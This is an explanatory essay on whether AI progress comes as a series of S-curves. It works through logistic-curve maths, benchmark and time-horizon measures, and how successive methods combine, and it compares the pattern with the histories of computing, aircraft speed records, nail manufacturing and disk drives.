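# AI progress as a series of S-curves, and how far ahead rapid gains can be forecast

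## What does it mean to say that progress comes in a series of S-curves?

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. According to one account of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), each broad method of improving AI systems follows such a curve, and the field has kept advancing because new methods arrived as older ones began to yield less. Forecasters often conclude from this that the gains of the next two or three years will come from methods already in development, while later gains depend on methods that nobody has found yet.

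In November 2024, for example, NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story, described disappointment at three leading companies. According to unnamed insiders, OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved less on its existing models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of ever-larger models, believed results from scaling up pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) had plateaued. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, thought the era of explosive AI growth might be ending.

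By then OpenAI was already selling a model built with the next method. In September, its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had introduced o1, which was trained to work through problems at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to rise from 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024) on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computing power, though OpenAI had trained this o3 on part of the public puzzle set and later released a different version. The gloomy reports and the high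 scores are compatible if one method was on the flat part of its curve while another had just reached the steep part.

### The curve itself

The standard form of an S-curve is the logistic function, also known as a sigmoid:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity of interest at time t, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. K is the ceiling, which y approaches but never passes. The rate, r, sets the speed of the whole rise, so doubling r halves the time a given climb takes. The date of the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten, is t0. At that date the exponential term equals 1, so the inflection point of a logistic curve always lies at half the ceiling, K/2.

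With a ceiling of 100 and a rate of 1 per year, y is 1.8 four years before the inflection point. It rises to 4.7, 11.9 and 26.9 in the next three years and reaches 50 at the inflection point. In the three years after that, it reaches 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3. In the first year y multiplies by 2.6, which is close to exponential growth (growth by a constant percentage). In the year that ends at the inflection point, it multiplies by only 1.9 but adds far more in absolute terms.

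The curve steepens and then flattens because the speed of growth at any moment is r × y × (1 − y/K), where y is the progress so far and (1 − y/K) is the share of room left below the ceiling K. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with the total number of cases in an epidemic. Each patient infects others, so cases multiply until hardly anyone remains to infect. An epidemic has a known mechanism and a countable population, whereas an AI method has no such obvious stock to exhaust. Alexander's main complaint is that people who know a curve must flatten often talk as if they also knew when.

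### What counts as a method

A general-purpose method, or "method" for short, is a technique that improves AI systems on many kinds of task at once and works better with more computing power. Economists use the similar term "general-purpose technology" for inventions that spread through a whole economy, such as the steam engine or electricity, whereas methods are techniques within one technology.

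Pretraining is the oldest of the current S-curves. Developers feed a neural network large amounts of text or other data, and the network predicts what is missing. The training program compares each prediction with the real data, then adjusts the network's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes this process in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. The article reports that, historically, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tests. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws, though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,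 has called that a misnomer. In a podcast quoted by NDTV, he described them as "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain of it.

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model. Developers give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical puzzles, and the model writes out its working step by step. When the final answer is right, the training program adjusts the model to make that sort of working more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It suits mathematics and programming best because a computer can check the answers, and how far it extends to work that is harder to check is still disputed.

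Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a question, rather than during training. It can go toward a longer chain of reasoning or many separate attempts. On the AIME problems, OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% by taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% by using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said in a remark quoted by Hu and Tong that giving a poker program 20 seconds of computation per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

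80,000 Hours counts agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions towards a goal, as a fourth driver of progress. Developers give a reasoning model a memory and access to tools, and can then apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks such as making a purchase.

Others count the curves differently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treated reasoning training as an additional paradigm alongside pretraining, still early on its own scaling curve. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that reasoning was "a totally new method" in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He called it more like an emergent property of training with reinforcement learning. Yet in an essay the same month, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote of companies moving "further up the scaling curve" of reasoning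 models, which suggests that these models have their own curve. Anyone who claims that a new method arrives every year or two must first define what makes a method new, because a loose enough definition would let them find a new S-curve whenever they wanted one.

### What goes on the vertical axis

The shape of a progress curve can also depend on what is measured. Most AI benchmarks are exams with a maximum score of 100%, so scores can follow an S-curve even when a model's ability improves steadily. Suppose that ability rises by the same amount, a, every year, and that the model's chance of answering a typical question depends on the gap between its ability and the exam's difficulty, d. A common way to model that chance gives a score of 100 / (1 + exp(−(at − d))) after t years. This is the logistic formula again, with a rate of a, an inflection point at d/a, and a ceiling of 100 that comes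 from the exam.

Models do reach the top of real benchmarks. When OpenAI introduced o1, it said that leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two standard mathematics benchmarks, that the scores could no longer be used to distinguish them. According to 80,000 Hours, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems designed to stay out of reach, was saturated just over a year after its release. A flat line at the top or bottom of a benchmark chart is not evidence of a plateau in AI, if a plateau means a period in which capability rises much more slowly than before. The GPT models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, but they could have improved a good deal in that time without scoring higher, because the puzzles were still too hard for them.

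The time horizon avoids the fixed top mark. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, defines it as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Skilled people do the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. Each model then attempts every task about eight times. For each model METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%. (This curve runs over task length, not over calendar time, so its presence in the method implies nothing about whether progress will level off.)

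A horizon can in principle grow from minutes to years, but measuring it requires someone to write tasks that long. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds and GPT-4 a few minutes, while by September 2026 the leading models had passed 16 hours, beyond what the original task set could measure. At an 80% success rate the same models reached only two or three hours, so a horizon means little unless its success rate is also given.

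The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has no maximum score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models on a common scale. Harder benchmarks can therefore keep the index useful as models approach top marks on easier ones. The ECI is more abstract than METR's measure, though, because a point on the index has no everyday meaning in the way that an hour of skilled work does.

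Even with the measure settled, the choice of axis can mislead. A horizon that starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months reaches about 17 hours after four years. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, three-quarters of that rise falls in the last year, so the curve seems to shoot up suddenly. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same numbers make a straight line. A logistic curve has no S shape on a logarithmic axis. It starts almost straight and gradually flattens, and its slope has already fallen by half at the inflection point.

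The horizontal axis can also mislead, because many AI charts plot performance against computing power or money instead of time. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei gave a hypothetical but typical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. These results form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of cost, but the curve flattens sharply when plotted against dollars, since the step from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 million and the step from 40% to 60% an extra $90 million. "Diminishing returns" may therefore mean only that each further step costs more, which was true throughout the years of fast progress, or that the straight line itself has begun to bend, as the reports of late 2024 alleged.

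### Three claims

People who describe AI progress as a series of S-curves tend to run three claims together.

1. The levelling claim: each method brings fast gains and then levels off.
2. The arrival claim: new methods have kept arriving, and overall progress has lasted because of them.
3. The foresight claim: people can foresee the gains of the next two or three years, because those gains will come from methods already in development.

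Sutskever made a strong version of the levelling-off claim at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to supply the data. 80,000 Hours also expects each driver to meet diminishing returns at some point, but it says that pretraining still works and that its growth slowed because companies found more effective uses for their computing power.

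The claim that new drivers keep arriving is about the past. The same article says that one has appeared every one or two years, and deeper advances, such as deep learning itself, every ten years or so. Amodei made a similar point to the broadcaster CNBC at Davos in January 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, he recalled many occasions in his decade in the field when experts believed they had hit a wall and researchers then found a way past it. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has been more guarded about what this history implies. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports her saying that colleagues doubted every year that the pace could last, and that it did, but that this doesn't guarantee it will continue.

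The foresight claim does not follow from the other two. New methods could have arrived regularly for a decade without anyone being able to tell whether another was coming. The claim could also hold if no new method ever appeared again, as long as existing methods were far enough from their ceilings to keep improving for three years.

Versions of it are common among people who run AI companies, some of whom promise more than others. In the January 2025 interview that The Decoder reported, Amodei said he was "relatively confident" that models would "gradually get better than us at almost everything" over the next two or three years. A year later, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he again expected AI to surpass people at essentially everything within "a few years", but only if "the exponential continues". That forecast extrapolates a trend and doesn't depend on knowing which methods will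 sustain it. Sam Altman of OpenAI came closer to basing a forecast on methods when he said, also in January 2025, that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

80,000 Hours makes the most explicit case from methods, and its forecast is more modest. It expects all four of its drivers to continue until at least 2028, so its default expectation is "rapid progress for at least the next two years", barring a collective agreement to slow down or a major economic disruption. It does not claim to know how large the gains will be. It also expects at least one new driver by 2030, but this relies on the arrival claim, since it cannot say what that driver will be.

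## How can methods that each level off add up to steady growth?

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the futurist Ray Kurzweil held that any single technology grows exponentially for a time and then levels off, forming an S-curve. In his account, successive technologies form "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than those before it, and the cascade as a whole grows exponentially. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the computing needs of DNA research, similarly explains the long exponential trends in chips and hard drives as several overlapping S-curves.

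A series of S-curves can combine to produce exponential growth, linear growth, or growth that eventually stops. The outcome depends first on whether the contributions add or multiply.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose capability starts at 1 and five methods arrive, one every two years. If each method adds 10, capability grows linearly, to 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51. The first method multiplies capability by 11, and the fifth by only about 1.24. If each method instead multiplies capability by 10, growth is exponential, to 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. These are five equal steps on a logarithmic axis, because each multiplication by 10 adds 1 to the base-10 logarithm.

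Adding 9, then 90, then 900 takes capability from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, just as multiplying by 10 three times would. So a sum of S-curves can also grow exponentially, if each curve is ten times as tall as the last. Kurzweil's cascade needs something like this, but it still has to be explained why a new method would improve a strong system more, in absolute terms, than a weak one.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose an explanation for language models in which capability is the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning. They argue that reasoning cannot exist without a strong base model, and that a strong base model gains substantially from reasoning. This is a good argument that the two interact, but it doesn't show that they multiply. If they did, reasoning training would improve weak and strong base models by the same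 factor. Ge and colleagues call the assumption that the two multiply critical to their theory and say that it needs substantial work to validate.

The case for multiplying is stronger for the inputs to AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. These factors must multiply, for the same reason that length and width multiply to give an area. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". But effective compute is an input, not a measure of capability. Capability will also grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but only linearly if each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of capability. Genewein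 and colleagues leave open whether it will follow either path or something in between.

Economists have long modelled technical progress as multiplicative, but productivity data fit an additive model better. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) compares two forecasts of American total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Both forecasts use data from 1947 to 1983. One extends a constant percentage growth rate and the other a constant yearly increment. The two models fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but the constant increment came much closer to what happened between 1984 and 2019. If productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it rose by about 0.0245 every year, which was 2.45% at first but half that rate once productivity had doubled. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger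 than those of the additive model.

In Philippon's account, new general-purpose technologies changed the size of the increment. He found one such change in the United States in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again reported strong evidence for additive growth in the United States, even when the analysis started from a low prior probability that growth was additive. These findings remove any presumption that improvements in technology multiply by default, but they don't show that improvements in AI methods add, because an economy is very different from an AI model.

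Whether the gains from AI methods add or multiply also depends on the measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, doubling with each additional 6 percentage points or so. A method that adds 20 points to that share would therefore multiply the horizon by about 10, and a second method that adds 20 points would multiply it by about 10 again.

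The essay suggests that the exponential comes from the human working times used to calibrate the scale, since the time a person needs rises very steeply as tasks get harder relative to that person's ability. It also points out that if the horizon measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would, oddly, exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. "Methods multiply" is thus always a claim about a particular scale. It is most plausible for scales such as the time horizon, and the example below assumes one of these.

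### A worked example

Suppose that each method multiplies capability by 10 in total and that a new one arrives every two years. Each follows an S-curve in the logarithm, so that it multiplies capability by 1 before it arrives, by about 3.16 (the square root of 10) at its inflection point, and by 10 once it has run its course. With inflection points at years 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and earlier methods stretching back in the same way, the combined curve C(t) is:

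log10 C(t) = … + σ(r(t − 0)) + σ(r(t − 2)) + σ(r(t − 4)) + …

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, and r is again the rate. Measuring capability relative to its level at year 0 keeps the sum finite.

Capability multiplies by 10 every 24 months whatever the value of r, but r affects how evenly that growth is spread. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the average doubling time is 24 × 0.301, or 7.2 months.

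A logistic curve takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39 / r, to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, because it passes those points at r(t − t0) = −ln 9 and +ln 9. If each method follows such a curve on a log scale and makes this part of its rise in one year, r is 4.39 per year. If each method also raises capability tenfold in total, and inflection points are two years apart, a method at its inflection point adds r/4, or 1.10, tenfold increases per year. Its neighbours add almost nothing then, so the doubling time is 0.301 / 1.10 years, or 3.3 months. Twelve months later, midway between two inflection points, the older method has 1/82 of its rise left and the newer one has completed 1/82 of its own. Together they add only 0.106 tenfold increases per year, and the doubling time is 34 months. The plateaus would be easy to see, because capability multiplies by 6.3 in the twelve months centred on each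 inflection point and by only 1.6 in the next twelve.

If each method takes three years instead, r falls to 1.46. A method at its inflection point then supplies 0.366 tenfold increases per year. Its two nearest neighbours together add 0.141 and the more distant methods add 0.009, for a total of 0.516 and a doubling time of 7.0 months. Midway between inflection points, the total is 0.484 and the doubling time is 7.5 months. Growth no longer comes in steps, even though every method still levels off completely.

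The table adds a middle case and a delay. In the last column, the method due to reach its inflection point in year 6 reaches it in year 8, and every later method is also delayed by two years.

| Time each method takes from 10% to 90% | Fastest doubling time | Slowest doubling time | Slowest doubling time with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 months | 34 months | about 225 years |
| 2 years | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 67 months |
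| 3 years | 7.0 months | 7.5 months | 24 months |

With slow, overlapping methods, the delay produces the first visible plateau. Between years 5 and 7, capability multiplies by 2.4 instead of 10. With one-year methods, capability rises by only 6% over the same period. The old pace returns once the late method takes effect, but capability stays ten times lower than it would have been without the delay.

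The slowdown is milder if the later methods keep to their original dates. In the three-year case, the doubling time then peaks at about 17 months. Two methods reach their inflection points together in year 8, the doubling time drops to 4.5 months, and capability eventually catches up with the old trend. So a plateau followed by unusually fast growth may mean only that one method came late.

Computer chips are a real counterpart, with slower steps of about the same size. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip made each year by Fairchild and later Intel, from 1959 to 2013. It identifies six waves. In each, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The waves lasted nine years on average, so the rise took about two-thirds of the time between the start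 of one wave and the start of the next. This ratio places chips between the first two rows of the table, where plateaus should be visible.

The six waves are less certain than the overall rise. Burg and Ausubel fitted a curve with 18 adjustable parameters to at most 55 yearly data points, and their procedure for locating the waves favoured flat stretches. But on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, the six waves still scored better than the usual form of Moore's law, which is exponential growth whose rate changes once.

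### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Ge and colleagues give a formal result about products of S-curves, which they number Theorem 3.1. It concerns k methods whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, in units that make r equal to 1, and α must be at least 2. The theorem bounds f above and below in each of three periods.

1. Before time 0, f lies between one-fifth of exp(kx − αk(k + 1)/2) and the whole of it. This is exponential growth at rate k.
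2. Between times jα and (j + 1)α, where j runs from 0 to k − 1, f lies between exp(−α(k − j + 1)(k − j)/2) / 20 and exp(−α(k − j − 1)(k − j)/2). Ge and colleagues approximate this stretch by exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which grows at a steadily falling rate.
3. After the last inflection point, at time kα, f lies between 1/4 and 1. Growth is over, apart from at most a final factor of four.

The bounds for the middle period are loose. With three methods and α = 2, the upper bound starts more than 8,000 times as high as the lower one. The slowdown is easier to see from growth rates. With r = 1, the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is 1 − σ, the share of its rise still to come. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the growth rate of f is the sum of the shares the k methods have left. With three methods, it starts near 3, falls to about 2 after the first inflection point and about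 1 after the second, and then approaches 0. The growth rate never rises, and later methods only delay its decline.

This differs from the worked example, in which growth kept the same average pace for as long as methods arrived. Both multiply S-curves, but in the example the logarithm of each method's factor followed an S-curve, and the factor was 1 until the method arrived. In the theorem, each factor is itself an ordinary logistic curve, which begins near zero and grows exponentially from the start until its own inflection point.

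That assumption has strange results when applied to AI. Under the theorem, reasoning training would already have been multiplying capability at nearly its full rate in 2019, five years before o1. Adding a fourth method to a series of three would raise the growth rate before the first inflection point from 3 to 4, so a future discovery would change how fast AI had improved in the past. The formula also cannot represent an endless supply of methods, because the early growth rate increases without limit as k increases.

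The equation that Ge and colleagues fit to METR's data is more realistic on this point. It multiplies base capability by 1 plus a reasoning term, which is zero for any model without reasoning training, so an absent method leaves capability unchanged. They dropped this feature from the theorem to simplify the analysis. If we restore it and let each factor rise from 1 to 10, the product behaves much like the worked example, growing steadily while methods arrive and flattening when they stop.

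The final plateau in the theorem follows from fixing the number of methods in advance. The proof doesn't address whether method k + 1 will turn up. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in the idea that progress will plateau without significant breakthroughs, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming. In their abstract, they nonetheless present the proof as support for an inflection point "in the near future". The theorem contains no dates, so any date has to come from the fit to METR's data.

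### The conditions for steady growth

A series of methods that each level off can produce steady exponential growth only if their effects multiply on the scale being used, new methods keep arriving often enough, and the effects don't shrink. If each method multiplies capability by m and a new one arrives every T months, the average doubling time is T × log 2 / log m. For methods worth a factor of 10, the doubling time is 7.2 months if one arrives every two years and 10.8 months if one arrives every three years. If methods arrive every two years but are worth only a factor of 3, the doubling time is 15 months.

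Growth can level off even if new methods keep arriving, because their effects may shrink. Suppose each method raises the logarithm of capability by half as much as the one before. If the first multiplies capability by 10, the second multiplies it by 3.16, the third by 1.78 and the fourth by 1.33. Capability never reaches 100 times its starting level, however many methods follow, so a count of new methods alone would not reveal the slowdown.

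New methods can make up for having smaller effects by arriving more often, since two methods that each give a 3.16-fold gain together give a 10-fold gain. For growth to stay steady, the methods that arrive in each period must have the same total effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many incremental changes that add up, and less from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Many small improvements also produce smoother total growth than a few large ones, because more of them are under way at any moment.

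A long, straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore poor evidence of whether growth comes from one process that has hardly begun to slow or from a series of methods that have each leveled off in turn. In the three-year version of the example, the combined curve stays within about 1.2% of a pure exponential with a doubling time of 7.2 months. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect a difference that small.

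When new methods stop arriving, the resulting slowdown is also hard to see in the total until it is well under way. Suppose no method follows the current one in the same example. When this last method has had half its effect, the doubling time has lengthened only from 7.0 to 8.2 months. A year later it is 15 months, and a year after that it is 48.

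## Have other technologies advanced this way, and where did the series end?

Managers and economists applied S-curves to industry long before anyone applied them to AI. In the 1980s Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, taught companies to plot a product's performance against the research effort put into it. He attributed the slow start to learning and failed experiments, and the later flattening to a physical limit. Foster wanted companies to look for that limit in advance, because established firms tended to keep investing in the old technology while newcomers took the market with the next one. Since his horizontal axis was effort rather than time, a technology could stay at the same point on his chart for decades if nobody spent money on it.

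In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi offered an explanation for why progress follows such paths. He argued that engineers in a field share a "technological paradigm", a view of which problems are worth solving and how to approach them. In chipmaking, for example, the shared problem was how to make components smaller. He called the steady improvements that follow from a paradigm a "trajectory". His theory does not guarantee that a new paradigm will be ready when an old one is exhausted.

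Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves guarantees that progress will continue after each curve levels off. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that when a paradigm "runs out of steam", invention supplies a new one. He repeated the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), using the name he had given it in a 1999 book. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he eventually extended it back to the Big Bang and forward to the spread of intelligence through the universe, and many critics accused him of making a religious rather than scientific argument. His narrower claim about computers can be judged separately.

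### Computing

The evidence for that claim is a chart described by Kurzweil (2002) in *Where will technology lead us?*, which plots 49 famous computing devices from the past century. They belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, described only the fifth. Choosing famous machines somewhat exaggerates the pattern, since machines often become famous for being fast in their day, and dead ends are easily forgotten. But the overall rise is not in doubt. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, cites a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of computing fell by a factor of at least 2 trillion between 1850 and the early 2000s. On average, the cost took a little under four years to halve.

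A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, so its speed depends on moving metal. The Z3, a relay computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished in 1941, took most of a second to add two numbers. Valves switch a current without moving parts. ENIAC, which American engineers completed in 1945 with about 18,000 valves, could do 5,000 additions a second. But valves were bulky and hot, and they burned out. Transistors do the same job in a small piece of solid material, and computer makers moved to them in the late 1950s. During the 1960s, computer makers began using integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, while the leading AI chips of the mid-2020s have more than 100 billion.

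The transistor and the integrated circuit were both invented before the technology they replaced had shown most of what it could do. In Kurzweil's account, engineers shrank valves until they could shrink them no further, and "at that point, transistors came along". But researchers at Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, more than three years before the first commercial valve computers reached their buyers. They were looking for better components for the telephone network, not for a way past the limits of valve computers. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit in 1958, when computers made from separate transistors were only beginning to sell. The computer industry was lucky that these replacements were already being developed, partly at other people's expense.

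In the mid-2000s the clock speed of ordinary processors, the number of steps they take per second, began rising much more slowly because faster switching produced more heat than designers could remove. Designers instead put several processors on each chip. Programs that could divide their work among the processors continued to speed up, while others gained much less. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving, but only partly right in his 2002 prediction that the sixth paradigm would be computing in three dimensions. Manufacturers have since stacked memory chips in layers, but much of the gain in AI hardware came from doing many calculations in parallel on chips whose logic is still largely flat.

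### Airspeed

Aircraft went through a similar succession, and then stopped. These are some of the official speed records, all for crewed aircraft that took off under their own power:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 km/h |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 km/h |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 km/h |
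| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with air bypass | 3,332 km/h |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with air bypass | 3,530 km/h |

The record more than quadrupled in the 26 years to 1965, rose by 6% in the next 11 and has not moved since.

Propellers limit an aircraft's speed because the tips of the blades travel faster than the aircraft, and as they approach the speed of sound they waste more and more of the engine's power. It took 30 years for another piston-engined aircraft to beat the Me 209's speed record, and then by only about 3%. Here too, the successor was already under development when the Me 209 set its record. The British engineer Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in August 1939, four months after the record.

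The end of the series is harder to explain by physics. Astral Codex Ten attributes the last part of the rise to ramjets, which it says reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and uses its forward motion to compress the incoming air. The SR-71 had turbojets, but at high speed they worked partly like ramjets, sending some of the air around the core and straight to the afterburner. Heat was the main obstacle to going faster. At three times the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft's skin to several hundred degrees, so Lockheed had to build the SR-71 largely from titanium.

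Yet a pilot had already flown twice as fast in 1967, when an American X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h. That speed doesn't count towards this record because a bomber carried the X-15 into the air. In 2004 NASA flew a small uncrewed aircraft, the X-43A, at almost ten times the speed of sound. It used a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic throughout the engine. So 3,500 km/h was the limit of one kind of aircraft, and engineers knew of at least two ways to exceed it, rockets and scramjets.

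The evidence is stronger for Astral Codex Ten's claim that there was too little economic or regulatory will to build anything better. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work of photographing other countries, and long-range missiles made very fast bombers less useful. The United States funded a scramjet successor, the National Aero-Space Plane, but cancelled it in 1993. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 entered airline service.

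Further increases in speed also become less valuable. A flight from London to New York, roughly 5,600 km, takes about 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, the next doubling saves about 1.6, and the one after that saves 47 minutes, while the time spent at airports stays the same. Each doubling is also harder to engineer than the last. An airline could therefore foresee a point at which passengers would not pay for the next increase in speed, even without knowing the physical limits.

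### Nails

Few products have changed as little as the nail, so its price is a good record of progress in manufacturing alone. Sichel identifies three successive processes. Until about 1820, blacksmiths still hammered a substantial share of nails from iron rods, one at a time. In the 1770s and 1780s, American inventors had begun to patent machines that cut nails from thin strips of metal, and over the following century factories powered these machines with water, then steam and later electricity. The first American patent for wire nails dates from 1877. By the early 1890s factories were making them from steel in large quantities, and they remain the usual kind today.

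Between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century, the price of nails fell about tenfold relative to overall consumer prices, or about 1.5% a year. Cheaper materials helped, but Sichel finds that the largest cause was rising productivity in nail manufacturing as owners divided up the work and reorganised production. A skilled blacksmith needed about a minute to make one nail, while a modern worker can run seven machines that each make about 500 a minute, or 3,500 times as many in total. The price fell much less than output per worker rose because it also has to cover the metal and the machines, and because a worker's time costs far more than it used to.

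New processes could succeed even if their nails were worse in some respects. Early cut nails broke if a carpenter tried to bend over the protruding tip, a standard way of making forged nails hold. Wire nails grip less firmly than forged or cut nails, and at first they cost more per pound. But they were lighter, so a pound contained more of them and each nail cost less to ship. Someone who compared only holding power or price per pound would not have predicted that wire nails would start the next S-curve.

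Most of the fall in nail prices had happened by about 1930, and real prices have since risen. Sichel gives two main reasons: materials became more expensive, and American manufacturers moved into specialty nails when imports took over the market for basic ones. The move to specialty nails makes it hard to track the price of the same nail over time, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what manufacturers were selling. Progress also shifted from making nails to driving them. Nail guns reduced the labour required, and the cost of an installed nail has risen much less in recent decades than the cost of the nail itself.

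No fourth process has replaced wire nails the way wire nails replaced cut nails, and there is little reason to look for one. In 1810 Americans spent about 0.4% of national income on nails, slightly more than the share households spent on personal computers and related equipment in 2019. By 2017 the share spent on nails had fallen below 0.01%, so even a process that made them free would save the economy less than that.

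Nails had a long series of S-curves, but Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* also examines sectors where production costs have not fallen, and names housing, medicine and education as fields with much left to do. Histories of successive S-curves tend to leave out such fields, because people describe a technology this way only after it has improved several times. A list of famous technologies therefore overstates how often one S-curve is followed by another.

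### Do technologies really follow S-curves?

Clayton Christensen, later known for his theory of disruptive innovation, tested the S-curve idea on the disk-drive industry in a pair of papers. The paper on components found that parts such as the heads that read and write data improved along S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different points in different companies. IBM moved from heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, to thin-film heads at the end of the 1970s. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite and reached far higher recording densities than IBM had when it switched. Engineers at other companies had underestimated how much ferrite could still improve. Christensen concluded that forecasting a technology's maturity may cause the plateau, because a company that believes the forecast stops investing in the technology. Companies that switched early to new components gained no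 strategic advantage over those that stayed with the old ones.

His other paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), dealt with architecture, the way a product's components fit together. New companies had an advantage over established ones in architectural innovation but not in component innovation, so Foster's warning to established firms held for only one kind of change. The evidence comes from a single industry, though an unusually well-documented one with many firms solving the same problems at once.

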